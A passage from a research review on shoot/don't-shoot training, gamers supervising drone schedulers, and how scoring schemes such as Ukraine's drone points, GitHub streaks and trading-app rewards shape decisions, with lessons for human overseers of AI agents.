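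This counts against the idea that gamers are more trigger-happy, but it also means that their experience did not make them more careful. An instructor who judges trainees by their hits would be measuring their aim rather than their decisions. Blacker and colleagues found that performance on the two simulators was correlated and that the type of simulator did not affect decisions. They therefore consider a video game good enough for studying decisions, and recommend the military simulator for studying accuracy or testing experts.

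### Training people to stop

If a poor ability to stop leads to wrongful shots, training that ability should reduce them. Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015), in *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, tested this with a Nintendo Wii game in which players cleared rooms of armed enemies by squeezing the trigger of a pistol-shaped remote. Each room held three to nine enemies and one to five unarmed civilians, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training*. Players earned up to 100 points for each enemy they shot, lost 1,000 for each civilian, and earned extra points for speed, according to the association's *Itchy Trigger Finger?*

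First, 88 people played the game and took several tests. Those who took longer to stop an action tended to shoot more civilians. Motor impulsivity, a self-reported tendency to act without thinking, did not predict civilian casualties. Biggs, Cain and Mitroff contrast an "itchy trigger finger" with an "itchy brain", meaning difficulty stopping an action once it has begun.

They then randomly assigned 57 of these people to one of two kinds of computer training, each lasting an hour a day for three consecutive days. One group practised go/no-go and stop-signal tasks, and the other searched for objects in pictures. When everyone played the shooting game again, the people who had practised stopping shot fewer civilians than before, while the visual-search group did not improve. Because both groups trained for the same time and replayed the game, neither general effort nor a second try easily explains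 the difference.

The experiment supports the claim that this package of training reduced civilian casualties in this game. The researchers went further and concluded that stopping ability had a causal effect on casualties, but they did not measure stopping times before and after the training, as Rovers (2019) points out in a master's thesis, *Does stop-signal training improve response inhibition and reduce shooting errors*. The trainees may have learned to stop faster, or they may have become more cautious and waited for more evidence before firing. When Duke Today (2015) reported the experiment, the team did not yet know which part of the training worked or how long the benefit lasted.

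Rovers tried to separate the effects of the two tasks. Of 44 participants, 31 practised a stop-signal task and 13 a go/no-go task, for 22 minutes a day over six days. Before and after training, they played a shooting game in which an opponent sometimes drew a gun and then lowered it. Stopping times and shooting accuracy improved in both groups, and neither measure differed detectably between them. Both kinds of training may work, but without an untrained group, the improvement may also have come from playing the game twice. With only 13 people in one group, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the tasks.

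A more rigorous trial found no benefit for shooting decisions. Harris, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*, registered their analysis in advance and randomly assigned 73 students to one of two almost identical online tasks. Both groups searched arrays of pictures for a person with a weapon. One version also sometimes showed a conspicuous red item that people had to ignore. Each of the six sessions lasted about half an hour, and 49 students provided data for the main analysis.

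Students who had practised ignoring the red item improved more than the control group on another test of ignoring distractions, but this result is shaky because they started out worse and only caught up. On a shoot/don't-shoot test, the training made no detectable difference to hits, false alarms, reaction times or discrimination (d′). For d′, the data were about three and a half times as likely if the training had no effect as if it had one. For false alarms, the error that inhibition training is supposed to prevent, the data were inconclusive. A month later there was still no benefit.

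The Harris trial does not refute the 2015 experiment, because it trained a different skill. Its participants learned to ignore a distracting picture, whereas Biggs, Cain and Mitroff's trainees practised withholding and cancelling responses. Harris and colleagues also note that their participants worked at home without pressure, and that training may help only under stress. But they suggest that selective publication could also explain the earlier successes, since only a few experiments on inhibition training exist and researchers may have published only the positive ones.

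The strongest support for the training comes from *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?* (2019). Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues tested trained law enforcement officers, who fired live ammunition from their own service weapons before and after cognitive training, and report that the training made their shooting safer and more effective. This is evidence that the benefit isn't limited to novices with toy guns. According to Harris and colleagues, the experiment compared visual search and inhibition tasks with general working-memory tasks, so the gain may come partly from better searching as well as better stopping.

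### From the shooting range to real decisions

Biggs himself objects, in *Applying inhibitory control theories to shoot/don't-shoot decisions* (2022), that presenting these decisions as a go/no-go task builds in several assumptions about when force is appropriate. In such a task, every "go" picture calls for an immediate shot, and the only alternative is to do nothing. A police officer can also shout a warning, take cover or wait for a better view, and a person with a gun may be a colleague.

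A second 2022 paper by Biggs, *The missing consequences*, adds that experiments leave out what happens after a slow or wrong decision. In a real encounter, an officer may die by waiting too long or kill the wrong person, while a student who presses the wrong key in an experiment loses some points or sees an error message. Laboratory volunteers may therefore set a very different decision threshold from the one they would use with a loaded weapon.

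Good decisions also depend on where people look, and someone who looks in the wrong place will make mistakes however quickly they can stop. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, links accurate decisions both to shoot and not to shoot with efficient, precise attention. In one of these studies, elite officers who correctly shot armed suspects increased their fixation on the object in the suspect's hand from 18% to 71%.

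In an experiment described in *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, police cadets fired live ammunition at video scenarios, and training in gaze control and visual attention improved their decisions. On a simpler test of hitting a geometrical shape quickly, only a control group given traditional firearms training improved, so better marksmanship does not easily explain the gaze-trained group's better decisions. In a later experiment with cadets, described in *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios*, both groups performed close to the maximum, which left little room to compare their decisions.

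More realistic exercises may also help. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, 7 of 24 people shot an unarmed person before training with non-lethal ammunition against live opponents, and none did afterwards. The experiment had no randomised control group, so people may have improved partly because they knew what to expect the second time. *When failure is not an option*, which sets out a concept for police firearms training, argues that cognitive training has to resemble the situations where people will use it, and that general "brain training" does not carry over to real life.

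The evidence for transfer therefore extends only to the live-fire range, where it comes from few experiments. These experiments did not follow trainees into real operations to count wrongful shootings. Such shootings are so rare that researchers would have to follow many officers for years to get a meaningful count.

Supervising a machine resembles these experiments even less. The participants pulled a trigger or pressed a key, usually within a second or two, and their stopping times differed by a few hundredths of a second. A supervisor like CoSTAR's, with 15 seconds to check a robot's report, has ample time to cancel a keypress, so her mistakes are more likely to come from evidence she did not examine. Stopping ability would matter more if approval became so routine that she pressed the key within half a second of each prompt. A warning that appeared a moment after the prompt could then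 come too late, even for someone with excellent inhibitory control.

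## Game players supervising unmanned vehicles: speed, trust and a score to beat

People who supervise several drones at once mostly decide whether to accept a plan that software proposes and when to change it. Years of gaming could make a person quicker at such a console, or more willing to trust its software. In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare (2013) looked for both effects in 48 students and researchers at MIT.

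### Four vehicles and an automated scheduler

Each participant ran two 20-minute missions, supervising four simulated vehicles, one of them armed. The vehicles searched an area of land and sea for ten hidden targets, tracked the ones they found and destroyed hostile ones when the rules of engagement allowed it. Participants placed search tasks on a map instead of steering, and an automated scheduler assigned tasks to the vehicles. They could ask for a new plan at any time and compare it with the current one. A chat window delivered questions, intelligence about unidentified targets and new rules of engagement every five minutes. A "fog of war" overlay on the map, borrowed from strategy games, showed where the vehicles had recently searched.

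Everyone used the same screen, so the experiment can't show the effect of the screen itself.

The scheduler performed reasonably well, but people could beat it. A mission in which the human simply followed it covered 56.2% of the area. Participants averaged 63.0% and the best reached 85.0%, although 16 of the 96 missions fell below 56.2%. Someone who trusted the scheduler completely would therefore have covered about seven percentage points less than the average participant.

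Clare varied three things. Before the missions, a third of the participants read six quotes from earlier users praising the scheduler, a third read six complaints about it, and a third read nothing. During the missions, a live graph compared the area covered so far with a red reference line, which was set low for half the participants and high for the rest. In one of each person's two missions, the graph ran two minutes late. Whoever performed best overall won a $100 gift card.

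### Faster, but no better at searching

Clare defined gamers as people who played games at least once a week, and 18 people met that definition. All but one of them played action games, which in this study included strategy, racing and sports games as well as shooters.

People who played games more often spent a smaller share of the mission busy at the controls (a correlation of −0.45) and less time on each new plan (−0.29). They also rated their trust in the scheduler somewhat higher (0.22), but this difference faded during the mission and was gone by the end.

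Gaming had almost no correlation with how much ground people covered (0.008), but frequent players kept found targets in view for slightly more of the time (a correlation of 0.21).

Coverage is a poor measure of care, though. It seems to reward frequent small adjustments more than reflection, and people who scored higher on a questionnaire about monitoring their own thinking covered slightly less ground. A better measure of judgment is mistaken destructions, in which a participant destroyed a friendly target or fired when the rules forbade it. These occurred in five of the gamers' missions (14%) and nine of everyone else's (15%).

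So gamers worked faster and, based on 14 cases, did not appear to make more of the mistakes that matter most. That is too few cases to rule out a difference of ten percentage points in either direction.

Clare concludes that gamers are prone to overtrust automation. The ratings do show higher trust among gamers, at least early in the mission, and gamers also made 11% fewer mouse clicks. But overtrust means following the software when it is wrong, and Clare did not measure how often people accepted a bad plan. The best indirect evidence is a comparison of the 17 missions with the highest coverage and the 15 with the lowest. Trust started fairly low and stayed there in the high-coverage missions, while in the low-coverage missions it started higher and fell only as the mission went on, when there was little time left to recover. However, this comparison includes all participants, not just gamers.

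### The 10% gain from lowering gamers' trust

Clare later published the experiment with Cummings and Repenning as *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (2015). Its main result is that priming gamers to trust the scheduler less improved their performance by 10% compared with priming them to trust it more. Gamers who had read the complaints covered 66.0% of the area and those who had read the praise covered 59.6%, a difference of 6.4 percentage points, or roughly a tenth of the lower figure.

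Five gamers had read the complaints and six had read the praise. Clare's test gives p = .086, so if the quotes made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 9% of the time. Even this result overstates the evidence, because the test counts each person's two missions as separate observations, and they are likely to be similar. If they were perfectly correlated, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 6 points in favour of praise to 18 points in favour of complaints. Among gamers who saw the low reference line, the difference has p = .046, but that comparison has only four people in each group.

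It is also doubtful that the complaints lowered anyone's trust. Before the missions, gamers who had read them trusted the scheduler about as much as gamers who had read nothing (p = .78), while those who had read praise trusted it more. Neither the complaint group nor the praise group differed significantly in coverage from the gamers who had read nothing. If the 10% difference is real, it may be because praising the software to new users made them perform worse, which would be no reason to criticize the software to them.

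The way Clare arrived at the result weakens it further. Before the experiment, a computer model of human supervision had predicted that complaints would raise coverage among participants in general, but across all 48 people the quotes made practically no difference (p = .98). The effect appeared only when Clare split off the gamers. Since the overall averages were nearly equal, the effect must have been reversed among the other 30 people. By a rough calculation, non-gamers who had read the complaints covered about three points less than non-gamers who had read the praise. That gap may well be noise, and so may the gap among 11 gamers, which was twice as large. Clare acknowledges the small sample and asks for a larger one.

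The sceptical gamers asked for new plans more often and placed more search tasks, but they seem to have spent less time looking at each plan. Intervening more without reading more carefully can help when a mediocre scheduler will produce another plan within a minute, but it would be a bad habit on a console where a single intervention can do lasting harm.

The complaints may have done that kind of harm. Of the 14 missions with a mistaken destruction, 11 came from people who had read the complaints. That is 34% of their missions, against 5% of everyone else's. As few as six people could account for those 11 missions, so the contrast is less solid than the percentages make it look. Clare favors the explanation that these people had less attention to spare and missed a rule to hold fire. They took 61% longer than the praise group to answer one chat question and 46% longer to answer another,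 but three other tests of spare attention showed no difference, and neither did the share of time people spent busy.

Distrust of the scheduler did not make people careful in general. The scheduler planned routes and assigned tasks, while people identified targets and approved weapon launches. A warning about the scheduler was unlikely to improve people's decisions about targets and launches, and it may have drawn attention away from them.

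### A reference line to beat

Clare told participants that the red line on the graph showed the average of earlier users. It was actually either a low line, based on the weakest earlier performers and ending at 53.2% of the area, or a high line, based on the strongest and ending at 76.6%. Participants averaged 63.0%, which was 9.8 percentage points above the low line and 13.6 below the high one.

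| | Low line | High line |
|---|---|---|
| Where the line ended | 53.2% of the area | 76.6% of the area |
| Participants who wrote of pressure or frustration | 13% | 79% |
| Participants who wrote that they felt good about their performance | 46% | 0% |

Clare had hoped the high line would spur people to intervene more and cover more ground, but coverage did not differ between the groups (p = .96), and neither did the measures of how often people intervened. A few participants' comments suggest why. One with the high line gave up on the graph after always being below the line, while another kept changing plans to make the curve rise. One with the low line admitted they had probably slacked off.

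The line did change how people judged themselves. After each mission, the high-line group rated their confidence in their own performance 30% lower than the low-line group did, although the two had done equally well. The graph showed everyone's coverage accurately, but people based their confidence on the comparison with the line, so the display left them poorly calibrated. A designer who adds a benchmark to a console therefore needs to choose a representative one, or overseers will misjudge how well they are doing.

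By chance, the low-line group had more of the frequent gamers, who tended to rate performance higher. This imbalance could explain some of the gap in confidence, but not much, because the link between gaming and those ratings was weak (0.25) and the comments differed enormously. The imbalance is also unlikely to have hidden a benefit of the high line, since gaming was unrelated to coverage.

The experiment shows that an ambitious target can make work unpleasant without improving it. It did not test the effect of a public ranking or a reward for beating the line, since the comparison was private and the prize was the same whichever line people saw.

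### The delayed graph

The two-minute delay had a stranger effect on how accurately participants relabelled targets. Some targets started out as unidentified, and participants had to relabel them after chat messages identified them as hostile or friendly. They relabelled 71.4% correctly when the graph was up to date and 52.6% when it was delayed (p = .002).

This result is weak evidence about stale feedback, because the delay affected only the graph of area covered. The map, targets and chat messages were all live, so nothing participants needed for relabelling arrived late. Clare found no difference in what people did, such as how often they asked for new plans or how long they spent on them, and has no explanation for the result. Coverage didn't suffer (p = .49), perhaps because the fog-of-war overlay showed much the same information as the graph.

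People may have missed messages because they were puzzling over a graph that didn't respond to their actions, but this is a guess without a record of where they looked. Clare also compared many measures, so one striking difference could have arisen by chance. The finding should be tested in another experiment before anyone bases a design rule on it.

### When the software is better than the person

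Clare treats gamers' trust in automation as a weakness, while Lin, Wohleber and colleagues (2015) considered it an aptitude in *Video Game Experience And Gender As Predictors Of Performance And Stress*. Their 101 participants supervised four simulated drones for an hour. Those with more gaming expertise did better on a demanding surveillance task and trusted the automation more under demanding conditions.

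*The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (Lin, 2017), a dissertation that appears to describe the same participants, gives the details. The participants juggled nine tasks, two of which are relevant here. In the easier one, they had 30 seconds to count the diamonds among other symbols. In the harder one, they had 20 seconds to judge from a blurred picture whether hostile tanks were correctly marked, and then to authorise a weapon or refuse. In both, software recommended an answer, which was right 80% of the time.

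In the easier task, gaming made no detectable difference. In the weapon task, people with more action-game expertise tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.37), follow the software's recommendation more often (0.33) and leave fewer cases unopened (−0.29).

Following the software was a sensible policy in the weapon task, since accepting every recommendation would have beaten the participants' average of 75.7% correct by about four points. Even so, Lin's figures suggest that gamers did more than accept blindly. When a task has only two answers, accuracy minus reliance equals the share of cases in which people rejected wrong advice minus the share in which they followed it. One standard deviation of action-game expertise was associated with about 3.9 percentage points more accuracy and 2.7 points more reliance, so the balance shifted slightly towards rejecting wrong advice. The shift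 is too small to prove that gamers were better at spotting the software's errors, but it gives no sign of automation bias.

People who gamed more followed recommendations more often. This is reliance, so "more trust" describes the result only loosely. When Lin asked people directly how much they trusted the software, only two of 18 correlations with gaming were statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance. Stated trust did not predict reliance either. The phrase "demanding conditions" fits the harder of the two tasks, but not a heavier workload. The link between gaming and performance did not change when Lin varied the workload between roughly 6 and 14 tasks a minute.

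Lin also gave some participants approval requests and others a veto window, in which the software went ahead unless they overruled it. With the veto window, people followed the software slightly more often (75.6% against 72.8%) and left more cases unopened (7.1 against 5.1 on average). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, so here too, overall accuracy can hide unopened cases.

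Gamers may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to gaming. Men were about six points more accurate than women in the weapon task, but they also played far more, and the difference was no longer significant once Lin accounted for gaming experience. This is good evidence against choosing operators by sex. It doesn't show that gaming produced the skill because, as Lin acknowledges, self-selection is possible here too.

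### Confidence without time pressure

Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017), in *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators’ accuracy and confidence of decisions*, gave the most favourable verdict on gamers, describing them as less overconfident than other groups. They compared 15 gamers with 15 private pilots, 15 professional pilots and 15 people who had neither flown nor gamed. Everyone watched a 33-minute video of a simulated cargo flight from Liverpool to Blackpool. The video stopped 21 times for a decision, such as whether to leave the aircraft's software in control or take over manually. Participants had 45 seconds to choose one of three options and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Two experts had chosen the best answers beforehand.

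The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Gamers and professional pilots were more confident than people with neither kind of experience. The claim about overconfidence rests on a different measure, the correlation between each person's confidence and whether the answer was right. The evidence is clearest in the seven most dangerous decisions, where gamers had the highest correlation. The percentages and average confidence below are converted from the totals that Wheatcroft and colleagues report.

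| Seven most dangerous decisions | Correct | Average confidence (1–10) | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flying nor gaming | 59% | 6.7 | −0.10 |
| Gamers | 59% | 7.8 | 0.27 |
| Private pilots | 62% | 7.3 | 0.09 |
| Professional pilots | 67% | 8.2 | 0.04 |

The correlation shows whether people feel surer when they are right than when they are wrong. An overseer who does can double-check the cases she feels unsure about. But the correlation doesn't measure overconfidence. A person who rates her confidence at 10 for every right answer and 9 for every wrong one has a perfect correlation, yet she is far too confident in her wrong answers.

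The gamers look worse on calibration, which is the measure of overconfidence. They got the same number of dangerous decisions right as the people with no experience but were one point more confident about them. The gamers' advantage in the correlation is also uncertain, because neither the difference between groups (p = .41) nor the way it varied with danger (p = .25) was statistically significant. Over all 21 decisions, the private pilots had a slightly higher correlation than the gamers.

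Wheatcroft and colleagues also report that every group was far more confident when leaving control to the software than when taking over, which they read as some support for automation bias. But the confidence scores appear to be totals over unequal numbers of decisions. For the seven least dangerous decisions, professional pilots scored 43.6 for leaving the software in control and 19.2 for taking over. Each decision could score at most 10, so there must have been about five decisions of the first kind and two of the second. The averages per decision are then 8.7 and 9.6, so the professionals were, if anything, more confident when they took over.

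This experiment provides little evidence about haste, because the flight stopped for each decision, everyone had the same 45 seconds, and nobody recorded how quickly people answered. The gamers were also much younger than the people with no experience, with an average age of 22 compared with 39, and age alone could affect confidence.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

These experiments found gamers too trusting, usefully trusting and appropriately confident, but they measured different things. Clare asked people how much they trusted a scheduler. Lin counted how often people followed advice. Wheatcroft and colleagues asked how confident people were in their own choices, and that confidence can be high whether or not the choices favour the software.

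The experiments also differed in the quality of their software. Most of Clare's participants could outperform the scheduler, so relying on it reduced their coverage. In Lin's weapon task, relying on the software helped because it was right more often than the average participant. A gamer who tended to rely on software would therefore look gullible in Clare's experiment and skilled in Lin's.

That explanation reconciles much of the disagreement, but it assumes that the higher trust Clare's gamers reported and the greater reliance Lin observed are the same habit. In Lin's data, stated trust did not predict reliance. A skilled overseer also follows good software and overrules bad software, and the experiments don't show whether gamers do this, because each used automation of only one quality.

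Later research addresses the question more directly but doesn't settle it. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2016), in *Automation Reliability And Other Contextual Factors In Multi-Uav Operator Selection*, found that the personality traits associated with good performance depended on how reliable the automation was, and they advise considering reliability when choosing operators. Whether gaming experience helps could also depend on reliability. Ramallo-Luna, González-Torre and colleagues, in *Strategic Advantage in the sky. Gaming Expertise and Operational Efficiency*, report that gamers acting as drone pilots perceived a lower workload. That fits Clare's finding that gamers were less busy, but a lower workload doesn't show that they made better decisions.

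No one seems to have published a direct replication of the 10% result. A useful one would need many more than 11 gamers, and it would give both gamers and other people a good aid and a poor one, each with known errors planted in it. Researchers could then distinguish fast work from careless work, which trust ratings and area covered cannot do, by measuring how often each group accepted wrong advice and how long they looked before deciding.

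## Points and leaderboards: what a scoring rule teaches people to do

Managers who score an overseer's decisions can change those decisions without altering anything on her screen. The scoring rule sets a penalty for each kind of mistake, and the penalties determine how much evidence of harm she should want before she stops an action.

### Where the score puts the line

Suppose 2% of the actions an AI agent proposes are harmful. Before the overseer looks at an action, the odds that it is harmful are 1 to 49. The evidence she sees multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often such evidence appears with harmful actions divided by how often it appears with harmless ones. A warning that appears with 60% of harmful actions and 3% of harmless ones has a likelihood ratio of 20, so it raises the odds to 20 to 49, or a 29% chance of harm.

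Stopping the action makes sense when the odds of harm, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. If p is the share of actions that are harmful, signal detection theory tells her to stop when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the line is 49 × 1/100, or 0.49. She should stop the action with the warning, and even an action with neutral evidence (a likelihood ratio of 1), because a 2% chance of so large a loss outweighs a 98% chance of a small one. If the score penalizes both errors equally, the line is 49. The warning is now too weak to reach the line, so she scores better by allowing the action, despite the 29% chance of harm.

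The table applies both lines to 10,000 actions, 200 of them harmful. It assumes normally distributed evidence and an overseer with a d′ of 2.49, the same as the invented reviewer who worked at her own pace.

| | Line at 0.49 | Line at 49 | Allows everything unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped (of 200) | 187 | 75 | 0 |
| Harmless actions stopped (of 9,800) | 1,655 | 24 | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 83.3% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
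| Total cost, if a miss costs 100 and a false alarm 1 | about 3,000 | about 12,500 | 20,000 |

With the line at 49, she stops only about one action in 100 and misses most of the harmful ones. Her total cost is higher than the 9,800 she would incur by stopping every action unread. Yet she would rank first on accuracy, and the overseer who kept the line at 0.49 would rank last, well behind the colleague who reads nothing. Poorer evidence makes the effect more extreme. With a d′ of 1, an overseer who follows the equal-cost score catches about one harmful action in 3,000.

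This can happen even when the rules set unequal penalties. Suppose they deduct 100 points for a miss and one for a false alarm, but only one miss in 100 is discovered, while someone complains about every sound action she stops. She then loses an average of one point per miss, the same as for a false alarm, so the cutoff that maximizes her score is back at 49. If the score also counts cases cleared per minute, she has a reason to read less of each case.

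### Ukraine's points for drone units

The largest live case of scoring in this field is Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, which rewards military units for what they hit. (Accounts of its start differ. Mills, in *How warfare has been ‘gamified’ in Ukraine*, dates it to soon after the 2022 invasion, with a revamp in 2025, while Al-Majdalani (2026), in *Gamified War in Ukraine*, puts the launch in 2025.)

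A unit films its strikes and uploads the footage to DELTA, the system that gives Ukrainian forces a shared picture of the battlefield. Each claim for points needs at least two videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*. Analysts in Kyiv check the footage, decide whether the drone merely hit its target or destroyed it, and award the points. The government keeps the full table of point values secret, but officials have made some of them public, and the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* includes several.

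| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Tank damaged | 20 |
| Soldier killed | 2 at first, later 6, then 12 |
| Soldier captured | ten times as many as for a kill |
| Drone operator killed | twice as many as for an infantryman |
| Jet-powered attack drone shot down | five times as many as for a piston-engine one |

The changes show how the government uses the table. It doubled the points for Russian personnel in September 2025, when Russia was relying more on small infantry groups. If a destroyed tank stayed at 40 points throughout, its value fell from 20 soldiers to just over three. The higher reward for drone operators followed in April 2026. The newest increase, for jet-powered drones, was announced on 4 December 2026 (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).

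Units spend their points on Brave1 Market, a government site where they order drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment from manufacturers at the Ministry of Defence's expense. Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) values the National Guard's total of more than 1.7 million points at $195 million, or roughly $115 a point, so 12 points buy about $1,400 of equipment. The ministry also publishes a ranking of units by points earned.

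The scheme grew quickly in 2026. By spring, about 95% of drone units were using it, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). Averre's *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (2026) cites ministry figures of about 105,800 drone hits in January and 257,264 in October, and more than 774,000 items delivered through the market by November. The market took orders worth $1 billion in its first year.

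These figures don't show how much of the rise in hits the points caused. Units also had far more drones, many of them bought with points. The scheme also gives crews a reason to record and submit hits they might not have reported before. And a hit means only that a drone reached its target, which may have survived.

### The case for the scheme and the objections

Mykhailo Fedorov, the former minister behind the scheme, described it to the BBC mainly as a source of good data. Because every claim comes with video, the army learns which weapons work, and Ukrainian developers train target-recognition software on the footage. Units that use up drones quickly can replace them with models that suit them, without waiting for central procurement. Some soldiers also find the scheme encouraging. One from the 22nd Mechanised Brigade told the BBC that little else still motivated his exhausted comrades.

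The scheme also lets the government steer thousands of crews towards its priorities without giving each one an order. "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes," Fedorov said. The best-known change is weak evidence for this, though the claim is plausible. After the reward for hitting infantry doubled, Ukrainian officials reported more than 35,000 Russian soldiers killed or badly wounded in one month in spring 2026. But the head of Brave1, the agency that runs the market, told The Washington Post that the Russians had by then pulled back their vehicles and were sending small groups of infantry instead. Crews had more infantry to target, so they would probably have hit more under the old values too.

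A score can also reward restraint, and this scheme rewards more than killing. The tenfold reward for a prisoner gives a crew a reason to accept a surrender, and Al-Majdalani notes that evacuating a wounded comrade with a ground robot earns more than hitting an infantry position.

A better objection is that crews may do things that earn points but don't help win the war. A soldier whom the BBC calls Dymytro complained that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits. He also said that some would attack an already disabled vehicle to earn more points. This is believable because a destroyed tank is worth twice as many points as a damaged one. Finishing off a damaged tank can make sense if the Russians might recover and repair it, but otherwise it wastes a drone. This is one soldier's account, and it doesn't show how often this happens.

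Al-Majdalani adds risks that follow from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Crews might choose high-scoring targets over ones that matter more at that moment, or send several drones at the same target. They might also neglect work that earns few points, such as repairs. He does not document cases of these problems. The government can address some of them by changing the points table, as it did when it extended the points to reconnaissance and logistics.

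The published totals count only successes, so they don't measure how careful crews were. Judging that would require knowing how often crews struck something they should have left alone and how often they rightly held back. One of the winning videos described in The Philadelphia Inquirer shows a soldier throwing his hands above his head and starting to run before the drone reaches him. The article presents the gesture as panic. A count of hits doesn't record how the pilot understood it or whether there was time to consider it.

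The formula suggests that the points lower the amount of evidence a drone crew needs for a strike to be worthwhile. For a crew, acting means striking, and a false alarm is a strike on the wrong target. The BBC and The Philadelphia Inquirer describe ways to gain points but no deduction for a mistaken or wasted strike. Crews still have other reasons to avoid mistakes, because they face the laws of war and a wasted drone is a loss to a unit that has few of them.

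Most of these crews fly the drones themselves and choose when to strike, while an AI agent's overseer reviews what a machine proposes. A points system that rewarded an overseer's output would favour approval, and so would lead to missed errors rather than false alarms. Ukraine has shown that an army can run a points system on a very large scale and adjust it quickly, but there is no measurement from its experience of how the score affects anyone's judgment.

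### Streak counters on GitHub

To find out what a score causes, researchers need to see what happens when someone adds or removes it. In May 2016 GitHub, a site where programmers build software together, removed two counters from every profile without warning. One showed the person's current run of days with at least one contribution, and the other showed their longest run so far. Developers could not prepare for the removal, so a sudden change in their behaviour is good evidence of the counters' effect. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) analysed the records of 433,138 developers in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*.

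Many developers abandoned long streaks soon afterwards. Among streaks that lasted at least two weeks, 4.4% of those begun in early 2016 lasted more than 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those begun in early 2017. In streaks of 60 days or more, the share of days with just one contribution fell from 36% to 32%, which suggests that some people had been doing the minimum needed to keep a streak going. The share of work done at weekends also fell, but even among developers with streaks of 20 days or more it fell only from 24.3% to 24.0%.

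Year-to-year comparisons can reflect other changes on the site. This is less of a concern for the weekend result, because when Moldon and colleagues repeated the analysis with false dates before the real one, no other week showed as large a drop. Their claim that the counters spread streaks between friends is weaker. For streaks of eight days or more, connected developers resembled each other about as much a year later as before, and the resemblance fell only for longer streaks.

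The researchers suspect that contributions made to save a streak were of little use. The counters affected when people worked and how they spread out their contributions, but the researchers didn't measure the quality of anyone's work, so it is unknown whether the code got better or worse without the counters.

### Points and prizes in trading apps

Financial regulators have run randomised trials of points because they worry trading apps encourage people to trade too much. The trials are useful here because the points rewarded participants just for acting, even though they had reason to think first.

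The Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022) describes a trial in which 2,430 Canadians invested $10,000 of play money over seven simulated weeks. The more their portfolios were worth at the end, the more real money they received. Some also earned points for each purchase or sale. The points were worth almost nothing, but the people who could earn them made 39% more trades than people without points.

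A larger British trial found a smaller effect. Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2024), in *Digital engagement practices*, gave more than 9,000 people five minutes to trade, with the option of earning money by transcribing text instead. One group had a 70% chance of winning points each time they bought, and more points improved their chance of winning a £10 prize draw. The draw was worth about a tenth of a penny to each person, yet this group made 12% more trades than people who saw a plain app. Gathergood and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller than in Canada because their participants paid a fee on each trade. If so, a visible fee for acting weakens the effect of points.

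The trial also recorded how often people opened the information on an investment's risk and past performance, which is a closer measure of care. People in the control group did so 12.3 times on average and made 13.6 trades. The points group made 1.6 more trades but did not look up significantly more information. If their look-ups stayed at 12.3, they consulted the information about 0.81 times per trade instead of 0.90. This is a rough measure, since one look can inform several trades, but it suggests that the points group traded more and read less for each trade.

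Participants with points did not earn worse returns, but the experiment could hardly have detected a difference. Each extra trade lowered returns by about 0.1 percentage points, so 1.6 extra trades would lower them by about 0.16 percentage points. Returns varied between people with a standard deviation of 28.6 percentage points, largely through luck. *Playing the market* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues) found in data from real accounts that large losses were 4.8 percentage points more common on apps with many such features than on apps with few. The paper warns that this does not show the features caused the losses, since different people may choose different apps.

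Leaderboards had less effect on how often people traded. The British one ranked people by their returns and did not significantly raise the number of trades, probably because trading more did not in itself move anyone up the table. However, people who saw it bought 6% more shares. In a later Canadian experiment, reported in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Gamification Revisited* (2024), people with a leaderboard made 2.5 fewer trades than the control group.

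The Ontario regulator then tested game features that promote diversification, which investors should want because spreading money across investments reduces risk. More than 4,000 Canadians divided play money among eight stocks, and some saw a score, a goal, a leaderboard or badges for diversifying. According to GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca, the regulator's site for investors, all four raised diversification by 3.5% to 4.5%. TradeInformer's *Canadian regulator’s study shows gamification can improve retail investor behaviour* adds that the format mattered less than drawing people's attention to diversification.

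The same devices encouraged pointless trades in one trial and sounder portfolios in another, depending on what earned the reward. This counts against a general rule that points make people careless. The result is less encouraging for oversight, because a computer can calculate diversification as soon as someone buys a stock, while it may take months to learn whether an overseer was right to allow an action. Managers who want a number immediately will be tempted to count approvals.

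### Ranking employees by their use of AI

In 2026, several technology companies or their employees began ranking staff by how many tokens (the fragments of text that AI models process) they used. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that some people left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The top user used about 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which would cost at least $1.4 million at the list price of one of Anthropic's models.

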